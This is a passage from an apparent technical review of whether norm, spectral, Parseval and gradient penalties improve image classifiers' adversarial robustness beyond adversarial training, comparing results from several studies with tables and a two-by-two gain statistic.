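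Weaker regularisation gave mixed results. With ℓ1 norm decay at 10⁻⁴, three of the networks gained between 1 and 3 points, but RegNetX lost almost 7. Some strong limits also helped. When Liang and Huang clipped the singular values of ResNet-18 at 0.1, the tightest threshold they tried, robust accuracy was 44.1%, 7 points above the baseline, while clean accuracy fell by only about 1 point. These results support their claim that smaller norms do not reliably improve robustness, but they do not show that smaller norms generally reduce it.

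Batch normalisation complicates the interpretation, because in some runs the norms of the normalisation layers exploded as norm decay reduced those of the convolutions. Liang and Huang therefore also capped the norm of each normalisation layer at 5. Robust accuracy mostly stayed close to the baseline, although the best VGG-11 reached 64.9%. Combined with the stronger penalties, the cap stopped some of the networks from learning at all. But a cap of 5 is loose in a deep network. ResNet-18 has 17 convolutions along its main path, each followed by normalisation, so the cap allows the product of the normalisation layers' norms to reach $5^{17}$, or about 800 billion. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a regulariser kept each convolution and its normalisation layer small together.

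### The norms of adversarially trained networks

Liang and Huang then trained the same four architectures with adversarial examples, using ordinary PGD training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, and measured the layer norms. The last two methods add a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean image and the attacked one. The adversarially trained networks were much more robust under AutoAttack at 8/255, but their layer norms were similar to or larger than those of the ordinary networks. In the layer-by-layer comparison, RegNetX and SENet-18 had much larger norms after adversarial training.

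Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) provides the opposite case, a network designed to have small norms. It forces every convolution to be orthogonal, so no layer has a spectral norm above 1. The best published BCOP model had 72.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained models at the time. The comparison is a little unfair to BCOP, which limits ℓ2 stretching, whereas the attack had an ℓ∞ budget. But it shows that small layer norms are not enough for robustness at the budget that most of the literature uses.

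These measurements agree with those of Bietti and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues, so the dispute is about how to interpret the larger norms. Xiao and colleagues considered them a likely cause of poor generalisation, which a regulariser might correct. Liang and Huang took them as evidence that large norms do no harm.

Comparing adversarial with ordinary training cannot settle this, because adversarial training changes many things at once and its benefits could easily outweigh any harm from larger norms. In networks with batch normalisation, the norm of a convolution also depends on a scale that doesn't affect the output. The learning rate may also have contributed, since the adversarial runs started at 0.1 and the experiments with norm regularisers at 0.01. The right test is to train two networks adversarially and limit the norms in only one. Liang and Huang did not report such a test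 for norm decay.

### Local smoothness as the price of small norms

Liang and Huang suggested why limiting the norms might reduce robustness. A network's output must change steeply somewhere to separate the classes. With unconstrained weights, training may find a solution that separates them well and is also smooth near the data. A limit on the weights rules out some of these solutions, and the remaining ones with high clean accuracy may be less smooth near the data. Ordinary training selects for accuracy, so it would then produce a less smooth network.

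This is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it by measuring local Lipschitz constants. It also depends on the kind of training. The ordinary loss depends only on the clean image, so it does not penalise steepness nearby. The adversarial loss rises when the network is steep near an image, so adversarial training favours keeping the network smooth even if the weights are limited. The trade-off could then appear as lower clean accuracy instead. The CIFAR-10 results of Araujo and colleagues fit this better, because their penalty lowered clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy.

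### The distribution of a matrix's weight

One reply to the scale argument is that the size of a matrix only partly determines its operator norm. Two layers with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a Frobenius norm of 2, but their spectral norms are 2 and 1. The first layer amplifies only one direction, and an attacker who finds that direction gets twice the amplification available in the second layer. Rescaling either layer would not change the ratio between its two norms.

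Barsbey and colleagues built a theory on this separation of structure from scale. They call a list of values *compressible* if a few large entries account for nearly all of it. A matrix with compressible singular values is close to low-rank. When the sizes of its rows are compressible, a few neurons dominate the layer, and an engineer can remove the others with little loss of accuracy. Many training methods deliberately encourage this structure because compressible networks save memory and computation.

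Let the $k$ largest singular values make up a share $1-\epsilon$ of the total, and let the $k$th be smaller than the first by a factor of $1-\beta$. For a matrix of size $h\times h$, Barsbey and colleagues proved that

$$\lVert W\rVert_2\le\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\lVert W\rVert_F$$

In the proof, the $k$th singular value is at most the average of the top $k$, which is $(1-\epsilon)/k$ times the sum of all the singular values. The largest singular value is the $k$th divided by $1-\beta$. The sum of all $h$ singular values is at most $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of their summed squares.

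They also proved a lower bound, $\sqrt{(1-h\epsilon^2)/k}\;\lVert W\rVert_F$. The table gives both bounds for three matrices with a Frobenius norm of 2, with $k$ set to the number of non-zero singular values, which makes $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ zero.

| Singular values | $k$ | Lower bound | Spectral norm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
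| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both bounds fall as the weight spreads over more directions. A similar result for rows applies to the ℓ∞ operator norm, which grows when a few rows dominate. To bound a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiplied the layers' bounds together, with correction factors for how well the strongest directions of neighbouring layers line up. These factors follow the idea of Scaman and Virmaux and partly answer the objection that the product bound is too loose. For a two-class classifier, the logistic loss under an attack of size $\varepsilon$ then exceeds the ordinary loss by at most the product of $\varepsilon$, the network's bound and a norm of the last layer.

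They trained small networks of various ranks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The bound was about ten times too large, but its correlation with the measured increase in loss under attack was 0.947. The global bounds also correlated closely with how far attacks moved the networks' internal representations of 1,000 test images. So the link between global and local sensitivity, which Liang and Huang showed can fail in principle, held in these networks. The networks had only two hidden layers, though, and differed only in rank.

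### Sparse and low-rank penalties under adversarial training

The theory implies that a penalty can reduce a network's norms and still make it less robust for its size. The table compares three ways of reducing the spectral norm of a matrix with singular values (2, 1, 1, 1) to 1. The *nuclear norm* penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values, so it lowers them all at the same rate until they reach zero. The last column shows each result rescaled to a Frobenius norm of 2, so that only the structure differs.

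| Method | Singular values | Spectral norm after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.51 |
| Weight decay | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.51 |
| Nuclear norm penalty | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Clipping at 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Weight decay changes only the scale, clipping spreads the weight more evenly, and the nuclear norm penalty concentrates it. If later layers or batch normalisation restore the scale, only the distribution of the weight still matters.

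Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, using a nuclear norm penalty and resetting the layer's Frobenius norm to a fixed value at every step. As the penalty grew, robust accuracy fell sharply. The attacks aligned more with the strongest singular directions, and in the hidden layer the perturbations grew larger relative to the image. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy also fell when they made fully connected networks and ResNet18 sparser or lower in rank.

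They then repeated the ResNet18 experiments with adversarial training, the case that matters for the added gain. Half of each training batch was PGD examples, with a budget of 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks or 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks. They penalised the sum of the filters' norms divided by the square root of the sum of the squared norms, to make whole filters negligible without shrinking the weights overall. They lowered the rank by replacing each layer with a product of smaller matrices. They measured robust accuracy mainly with AutoPGD, an improved version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack.

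Adversarial training raised robust accuracy at every level of compressibility, but the relative loss from compressibility stayed about the same as with ordinary training. This held for sparse filters under ℓ∞ attacks and for low-rank layers under ℓ2 attacks. However, the two kinds of training were tested at different budgets. Barsbey and colleagues attacked the ordinarily trained networks with only a quarter of the usual budget, because at 8/255 these networks would have had no robust accuracy left to compare. One vision transformer, for example, fell from 11.1% at 2/255 to zero at 8/255. The comparison therefore shows that the harm persists under adversarial training, but its relative size is only approximately the same.

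This is evidence against one version of the redundancy argument. If adversarial training fully controlled the operator norms that matter, it should have compensated for the concentrated weights, but it did not. The effect also persisted after a network was transferred to a new dataset.

Barsbey and colleagues found that structure and scale also differ in how they affect vulnerability to *universal* perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many different images. Concentrating the weights made the networks more vulnerable, but enlarging the weights without concentrating them did not. This fits the theory, because a dominant direction in a layer amplifies the same perturbation for every image. The result also gives a network's global behaviour some practical importance, since a universal perturbation is not tailored to the neighbourhood of any one image.

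Penalties that change both the scale and the structure of the weights can help robustness or harm it. *Group lasso* adds up the ℓ2 norms of the rows, which shrinks the weights and pushes whole rows towards zero. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a very weak group lasso penalty slightly raised the robust accuracy of ResNet18, but stronger penalties lowered it. Barsbey and colleagues suggested that smaller weights help, but that more concentrated weights eventually do more harm. Feng and colleagues found a similar turning point when they shrank the norms of heavily pruned networks.

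A penalty on individual weights behaves differently because it sets scattered weights to zero within each row. This lowers the row's absolute sum relative to its ℓ2 length, which reduces the bound on the ℓ∞ operator norm. In the small MNIST-type network, an ℓ1 penalty of this kind offset the harm from dominant rows under ℓ∞ attacks, but not the harm from low rank under ℓ2 attacks, where the bound contains no such term.

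### What survives of each argument

The critics' argument about scale holds wherever a later layer can undo a change in the weights. A penalty that only shrinks convolutions before batch normalisation may have no direct effect on the function the network computes, and a low product of layer norms is not evidence that a network is robust. But Liang and Huang's experiments do not establish that norm limits are useless alongside adversarial training. In Farnia and colleagues' adversarially trained AlexNet, which had no batch normalisation, lower convolutional norms went with higher accuracy under attack.

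The defenders' argument about structure also holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "smaller norms are better". Barsbey and colleagues mostly made the weights more concentrated than usual and measured the damage. That damage doesn't imply an equal benefit from spreading the weights more evenly than adversarial training already does. They came closest to testing this with pruned networks, where they penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer and chose how much to prune from each layer separately. Together, the two changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning.

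Results for unpruned networks are less encouraging. Singular value clipping makes a layer's singular values more even, but at a threshold of 0.5 it reduced the robust accuracy of all four of Liang and Huang's ordinarily trained networks. The networks' normalisation layers could compensate for the clipping, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit. A regulariser is most likely to help if it limits each layer together with its normalisation and lowers the largest singular values without pushing the smaller ones towards zero.

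## How large the gain is with and without adversarial training

A regulariser may help an ordinarily trained network far more than one that adversarial training already protects. To compare the two gains, we need to test four networks under the same attack, with and without the regulariser for each kind of training.

### The two-by-two comparison

Let the letters stand for the robust accuracies of the four networks:

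| | No regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $a$ | $b$ |
| Adversarial training | $c$ | $d$ |

The regulariser's gain under ordinary training is $b-a$. Under adversarial training it is $d-c$, the added gain defined earlier. The difference between the two gains is

$$D=(d-c)-(b-a)$$

Suppose the four accuracies are $a=20\%$, $b=30\%$, $c=50\%$ and $d=53\%$. The regulariser adds 10 points to the ordinary network and 3 to the adversarially trained one, so $D=-7$. Because $D$ also equals $(d-b)-(c-a)$, it measures how much less adversarial training adds when the regulariser is used, which here is 23 points instead of 30. A negative $D$ means that the two methods' gains overlap, but it can't show which method makes part of the other unnecessary.

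The three positions predict different results. If the methods complement each other, $d-c$ should be clearly positive and $D$ close to zero. If adversarial training already provides the regulariser's benefit, $b-a$ should be large and $d-c$ close to zero. If layer norms are the wrong quantity to limit, both gains should be small. $D$ would then also be close to zero, so it is only informative alongside the two gains. Someone who has already decided to train adversarially needs only $d-c$, but many papers report only $b-a$, and $D$ indicates how far to discount it.

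### Parseval networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, measured all four accuracies for a 28-layer Wide ResNet. After each gradient step, their algorithm applies the update

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W$$

which is one step of gradient descent on the orthogonality penalty. It turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $(1+\beta)\sigma-\beta\sigma^3$. With $\beta=0.01$, the example layer $\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$ becomes about $\text{diag}(2.76,\,0.504)$. On the CIFAR datasets they used $\beta=0.0003$, a much gentler pull repeated at every step.

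The full method also changes the residual connections. An ordinary residual network adds the output of each block to its input, which can double a perturbation even if the block doesn't amplify it. A Parseval network instead takes a weighted average of the two.

For adversarial training, Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each batch with examples from a single-step attack. They tested with the fast gradient sign method, which is also a single-step attack. The table shows the gains of the full Parseval network over the plain one in percentage points. Perturbation length is given as a share of the image's length.

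| Data | Perturbation | Gain, ordinary training | Gain, adversarial training | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32% | 2.87 | 1.34 | −1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 4.43 | 1.15 | −3.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 5.14 | 0.14 | −5.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.89 | −0.34 | −2.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 1.02 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.32% | 6.67 | 6.35 | −0.32 |
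| CIFAR-100 | 0.56% | 9.14 | 4.63 | −4.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 10.79 | 2.15 | −8.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.2% | 6.70 | −12.22 | −18.92 |

For example, under the 1% attack on CIFAR-10 the four accuracies were $a=76.62$, $b=81.76$, $c=86.75$ and $d=86.89$.

The gain is smaller under adversarial training at every attack size. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training barely reduces the gain against the weakest attack but cuts it from 10.79 points to 2.15 against the 1% attack. On CIFAR-10, almost no gain remains against the 1% attack. The test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error in a difference between two accuracies near 85% is about half a point, and differences of 0.14 and −0.34 points are not distinguishable from zero.

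Part of the remaining gain comes from higher clean accuracy, not from better resistance to attack. With adversarial training, the Parseval network was 0.59 points more accurate than the plain network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but it lost slightly more accuracy under the 1% attack (9.19 points versus 8.74).

The loss of 12.22 points on CIFAR-100 is too large to be sampling error, but it may be specific to that network. Cisse and colleagues also tested a version with the orthogonality update and ordinary residual connections, and it gained 0.82 points over the plain network in the same setting. Its other gains on CIFAR-100, in order of increasing attack size, were 2.21, 0.40 and −3.50 points, so it was no more reliable overall.

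The gain from combining Parseval constraints with adversarial training depends on which method the network already uses. Against the largest perturbation on CIFAR-10, adversarial training added 15.43 points to the Parseval network, but the Parseval constraints added nothing to the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the combination was worse than either method alone. Cisse and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the combination is effective against larger perturbations.

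The baseline was fairly strong, because the plain networks had weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout. However, the attacks were mild. For an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is half the maximum, the largest perturbation in the table changes each value by about 3/255.

The overlap in the Parseval results may not carry over to other networks and attacks. The VGG-11 curves of Bietti and colleagues also cover all four cases, though without exact figures. In those curves, capping spectral norms helped mainly when combined with adversarial training. The lack of batch normalisation and the stronger test attack may explain the difference.

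### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A single-step attack can make a fragile network look robust. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a simplified orthogonality penalty and no adversarial examples. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 27% under the single-step attack and 0.03% under the multi-step PGD attack. Cisse and colleagues did not report results under PGD, so the gains of their Parseval networks trained without adversarial examples could be just as fragile.

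PGD can fail too. Lee and Chandrakasan identified three causes.

The most important problem for norm regularisers is a loss close to zero. When the correct class's score exceeds the next highest by a margin of about 17 or more, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that an attack needs to lower that score disappears. In a small convolutional network trained without regularisation, the average margin was 18.7 for images that survived a single-step attack and 7.2 for the others. Large weights increase the margin, so a network can appear more robust only because its scores are larger. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for this by computing the loss for the second most likely class, because that loss is large enough to give a usable gradient.

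Another cause is that a perturbation switches some ReLU and max-pooling units, so the gradient at the starting point no longer describes how the network behaves at the perturbed image. Replacing these functions with smooth ones when computing the gradient usually lowered accuracy under PGD by about one percentage point or less.

The last cause is too few attack steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a Wide ResNet with weight decay that grew tenfold every 40 epochs. Under five-step PGD, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for an unregularised network. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%, so the apparent benefit disappeared. Starting the attack in a direction where the gradient changes quickly made it succeed in fewer steps.

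The table shows how much these corrections matter for spectral normalisation without adversarial training. Each entry gives the Wide ResNet's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, first without regularisation and then with spectral normalisation in place of batch normalisation.

| Attack budget | Plain PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 1.59 → 25.62 | 1.23 → 23.50 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.02 → 7.50 | 0 → 2.25 |
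| ℓ2, 0.3 | 26.29 → 28.15 | 0.83 → 22.25 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 21.47 → 21.52 | 0.01 → 4.45 |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 15.20 → 18.72 | 0 → 0.03 |

A poor attack can exaggerate a gain or hide one. At 4/255, spectral normalisation appears to gain 7.5 points under plain PGD, but only 2.25 points under a stronger attack. Against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.3, plain PGD hides almost all of a 21-point gain because it overestimates the unregularised network's accuracy, putting it at 26%.

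These errors would not cancel in $D$. For an adversarially trained Wide ResNet, the corrections lowered accuracy at 4/255 only slightly, from 65.58% to 64.82%. A weak attack could therefore distort $b-a$ by many points while leaving $d-c$ nearly right. A regulariser's benefit may then seem to shrink under adversarial training when there was no benefit to begin with.

An easy way to check for this problem is to compare an attack that uses the network's own gradients with one made for a different network. The first should normally be stronger. Lee and Chandrakasan found the reverse for one unregularised network, whose accuracy was 14.04% under the attack using its own gradients and 13.22% under the attack made for a different network. This suggests that the network's own gradients are misleading.

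### Why a spectral penalty failed and a cap worked

Two of the studies seem to disagree about how much spectral limits help without adversarial training. Roth and colleagues found that Yoshida and Miyato's layer-by-layer penalty barely improved their seven-layer network's accuracy under ten-step PGD. Farnia and colleagues found that a cap on the layer norms by itself made AlexNet somewhat more robust.

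Roth and colleagues got the same result with ten rounds of power iteration per step as with one, so a poor estimate of the spectral norm does not explain the failure. The penalty was also strong enough to have an effect, since it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, from 93.5% to 81.5%, but it added almost no robustness.

Batch normalisation is a more likely explanation, because Roth and colleagues' network had it and Farnia and colleagues' did not. Lee and Chandrakasan trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent under corrected PGD at 4/255, without adversarial training.

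| Regulariser | No batch normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| Weight decay | 3.08 | 0.01 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 5.21 | 0.06 |
| Spectral normalisation | 13.20 | not tested |

Both penalties helped a little without batch normalisation and not at all with it. A small benefit might not show when accuracies are this close to zero, but the pattern was similar under a weaker attack that takes a single step from a random starting point. Against that attack, the orthogonality penalty raised accuracy from 28% to 37% without batch normalisation and lowered it from 18% to 16% with it. The penalty was stronger in the network with batch normalisation, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

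Whether the norm is penalised or capped probably matters as well. At Roth and colleagues' setting of $\lambda=0.0003$, the penalty's gradient at a singular value of 3 is only 0.0009, so the value will keep growing if growth lowers the classification loss faster than that. In the table, spectral normalisation, which controls the norm directly as a cap does, was far more effective than either penalty. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points, while the penalties did not lower it, so some of its advantage may come from being a stricter limit.

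The two studies also chose the strength of the limit differently. Roth and colleagues tried 14 strengths between 0.00001 and 30 and selected one that gave about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training. This allows a fair comparison of how much robustness each method gives for the same loss of accuracy, but it is a poor test of whether the penalty can help at all, because a weaker penalty might have done better. In Liang and Huang's experiments, weak norm penalties helped some networks that stronger ones harmed. Farnia and colleagues chose their cap by accuracy on held-out images, which gives the regulariser its best chance of helping.

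The two findings are therefore compatible. A firm limit on the layers' norms can give an ordinary network some robustness if no later layer undoes it, while a penalty on a network with batch normalisation may give none. But adversarial training provides much more. The adversarially trained version of the small network had 52% accuracy under the same attack, four times that of the spectrally normalised version.

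This evidence concerns only $b-a$. Roth and colleagues did not report combining the layer-by-layer penalty with adversarial training. Lee and Chandrakasan used weight decay in all their adversarially trained networks, so they did not measure $c$ even for weight decay.

### Floors and ceilings

Whether a gain appears can also depend on the size of the attack. Barsbey and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different shares of adversarial examples in each batch. The table shows the model's robust accuracy in percent at four ℓ∞ budgets.

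| Test budget | No adversarial examples | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| 4/255 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 26.3 | 37.1 | 39.0 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 17.9 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Training with 5% adversarial examples adds 22 points of accuracy at an attack budget of 2/255 and almost nothing at 8/255. The networks are the same in both rows, but at 8/255 the attack succeeds on nearly every image, with or without adversarial training. Accuracy cannot go below zero, so a large budget hides differences between networks (a *floor effect*).

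In a two-by-two comparison, an attack strong enough to reduce ordinary networks to roughly zero accuracy hides the regulariser's gain under ordinary training and so pushes $D$ upwards. Suppose a regulariser would add 10 points to an ordinary network at 2/255, but the researchers test at 8/255, where $a$ and $b$ are both zero. If it adds 3 points to an adversarially trained network at 8/255, it will seem to work only in combination with adversarial training. This may partly explain why Bietti and colleagues' caps did so little by themselves. A very small budget pushes $D$ downwards, because an adversarially trained network then classifies nearly as many attacked images correctly as clean ones, which leaves the regulariser little to add.

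Even between the extremes, equal gains in percentage points may not be equal improvements. If $a=1$, $b=3$, $c=50$ and $d=55$, the regulariser's gain in points is larger under adversarial training, 5 against 2. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for accuracy $p$, its gain is much smaller, 0.20 against 1.12, so the sign of $D$ depends on the scale. The Parseval result on CIFAR-10 doesn't have this ambiguity, because under the 1% attack the gain nearly vanishes in points and also falls from 0.31 to 0.01 in log-odds.

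### Untuned baselines and the enforced-Lipschitz study

Barsbey and colleagues' table also shows how a weak baseline can make a regulariser look better than it is. Raising the share of adversarial examples from 25% to 50% adds 6.6 points at 8/255. A regulariser that gained 5 points over the 25% version would look useful, but using more adversarial examples would have done better. The best share also depends on the test, since the 25% version was slightly ahead at 2/255.

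A baseline can differ in other ways, such as the optimiser. The earlier comparison of two fully connected networks with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 comes from *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025). Under attack, the network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly. The average probability it gave to the correct class also fell more slowly, though it started lower.

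The network with the larger bound used weight decay and the common optimiser AdamW. The other used *spectral soft cap*, a new way of limiting the weights, and Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a fixed spectral norm. Spectral soft cap changes each singular value in two steps:

$$\sigma'=\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3,\qquad \sigma''=\sigma'+\alpha\sigma'^3$$

For small values, the two steps nearly cancel. With $\alpha=0.03$, they turn $\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$ into about $\text{diag}(2.51,\,0.50)$. Because Muon's updates have a known size, the algorithm can set $\alpha$ to keep every norm below a chosen maximum. However, Newhouse and colleagues also found that Muon alone gave a better trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound than AdamW, even with ordinary weight decay, so some of the gain in robustness may come from the optimiser. Neither network had adversarial training, so the result is another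 estimate of $b-a$.

Despite the paper's title, the robustness test did not involve transformers. The transformer experiments instead show that enforcing a bound can make predictions less accurate. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which is far too large to guarantee anything about robustness. A two-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare reached a lower loss than its reference baseline with a bound below 2, though Newhouse and colleagues cautioned that this baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

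### A decisive test

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train all four networks with the same architecture, data and optimiser. They would tune the adversarial baseline, including its training budget, share of adversarial examples and weight decay, with as many trials as they use for the regulariser. They would pick every checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images, to allow for robust overfitting.

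The network should have no batch normalisation layers that could undo the regulariser, unless the regulariser limits them too. Reporting the norms at the end of training would make a null result easier to interpret, because if the norms had barely changed, the experiment would not have tested whether smaller norms help.

The attacks should include AutoAttack and examples transferred from other networks, with enough steps that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. Several ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are necessary, including some at which all four networks have robust accuracy well above zero and well below their clean accuracy. The results should include curves of robust accuracy against clean accuracy, like those of Bietti and colleagues.

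Detecting small effects requires repeated training runs. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point. $D$ combines four such accuracies, so its error is about one point if they are independent, not counting variation between training runs. Testing all four networks on the same images reduces the sampling error, but a single set of runs still could not establish a $D$ of one or two points.

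The most useful addition would be a fifth network, trained without the regulariser but with enough extra adversarial training to match the combined network's clean accuracy. If the combined network is still more robust, the regulariser has added robustness that stronger adversarial training could not.

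## Whether a penalty near the data is redundant

Adversarial training acts near the training images, so if the redundancy argument is right, penalties that also act there should help an ordinarily trained network a lot and an adversarially trained one very little. The premise holds for modern image classifiers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two Swin transformers of the same size on 10,000 ImageNet images. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 3,892 for the ordinary model and 37 for the adversarially trained one. But for the adversarially trained model, the norm averaged 76 on images where the PGD attack succeeded and 11 where it failed, so a penalty might still reduce it further.

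### What each penalty controls

Each row of the Jacobian $J$ is the gradient of one class score, and the squared Frobenius norm adds up the squared lengths of the rows. To penalise it exactly, training runs one backward pass per class and then differentiates the total again with respect to the weights. A penalty on the loss gradient needs only one backward pass before that second differentiation, because with cross-entropy loss

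$$\nabla_x\,\text{loss}=J^\top(p-y)$$

where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Suppose $J=\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$ and the network gives the correct first class a probability of 0.9. Then $p-y=(-0.1,\,0.1)$ and the gradient has length 0.30. At a probability of 0.999 its length is only 0.003, while the squared Frobenius norm is 9.25 in both cases. A loss-gradient penalty therefore fades on confident images, as adversarial training does, and a Jacobian penalty does not.

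The penalty can be approximated with less computation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates the loss gradient from finite differences, which avoids the second differentiation, and reports training robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Random noise can also approximate the penalty, because small Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by an average squared distance of about $\sigma^2\lVert J\rVert_F^2$.

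*Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) proves that training on a one-step attack of size $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x\text{loss}\rVert_*$ to the loss of each image, up to terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. A penalty therefore adds something new only if it controls more than this gradient norm at the training images.

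| Penalty | Quantity it limits | What it adds to an attack step |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | $\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2$ | directions in which the attack did not move |
| Lipschitz constant of the loss | largest $\lVert\nabla_x\text{loss}\rVert_*$ in a batch | extra weight on the steepest image |
| Local linearity | largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane | curvature |
| TRADES | largest disagreement between the outputs for $x$ and $x+\delta$ | sensitivity measured without the label |

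### Lipschitz regularisation of the loss

Finlay and colleagues penalised the largest loss gradient in each batch on top of adversarial training. To first order their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_x\text{loss}\rVert_*+\lambda\max\lVert\nabla_x\text{loss}\rVert_*$$

One-step adversarial training contributes the middle term. The last term is a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant of the loss, because training covers only some of the inputs. Some of the networks also passed the class scores through a scaled tanh function, which stops the scores from growing very large.

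The table shows their results for ResNeXt-34, a 34-layer relative of the residual networks. The Jacobian norm is the largest gradient length of any single output across the test images. The attack is ℓ2 PGD, and the median distance is the perturbation length at which the model misclassifies half of the test images.

| Data | Training | Jacobian norm | Median distance | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
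| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 13.70 | 0.09 | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary + penalty | 3.22 | 0.21 | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 5.22 | 0.30 | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial + penalty | 2.14 | 0.31 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial + tanh | 2.40 | 0.61 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | All defences | 1.32 | 0.56 | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 1.89 | 0.05 | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary + penalty | 0.43 | 0.11 | 52.4% |
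| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.09 | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial + penalty | 0.46 | 0.11 | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial + tanh | 0.72 | 0.10 | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | All defences | 0.35 | 0.14 | 57.4% |

All the defences together cut the Jacobian norm tenfold on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training alone cut it at most threefold. For CIFAR-100, Finlay and colleagues report sixfold and threefold reductions, although the values in the table give 5.4 and 2.6.

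Robust accuracy did not improve in proportion to the fall in the Jacobian norm. On CIFAR-10, going from adversarial training to all defences divided the norm by four and added 1.4 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same step halved the norm but added 11 points. One reason is that the norm is the maximum over the test images, whereas accuracy is an average over them.

The table also allows the two-by-two comparison for the penalty without tanh. On CIFAR-10 the penalty added 34.9 points to the ordinary network and 1.0 to the adversarially trained one, very close to what we would expect if the penalty were redundant. For two other architectures, it added 0.2 and 1.5 points on top of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the penalty still added 7.0 points with adversarial training, compared with 26.5 without it.

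That remaining gain may come from weak adversarial training. Finlay and colleagues trained on one-step attacks of length 0.01, a tenth of the length used in the test, and did not tune this length. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Since the largest gradient in a batch is at least as long as the average one, the explicit penalty was at least ten times the penalty built into their adversarial training. Increasing the attack length in training might have given the same seven points. On CIFAR-100 the penalty alone beat adversarial training alone, which would be surprising if the training attack had been strong.

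The tanh layer's results are harder to interpret. The layer doubled the median distance on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed accuracy at 0.1. It also raised the accuracy of the ordinary network, with no other defence, from 0% to 27% under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, which is a typical sign that small gradients are making the attack fail. An attack that uses no gradients was weaker than PGD on every network, which is evidence against this explanation, but it had only 5,000 iterations per image. At the same ℓ∞ budget, the adversarially trained network with tanh had 37.6% accuracy without the penalty and 36.2% with it.

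### Smoothness and robust accuracy across training methods

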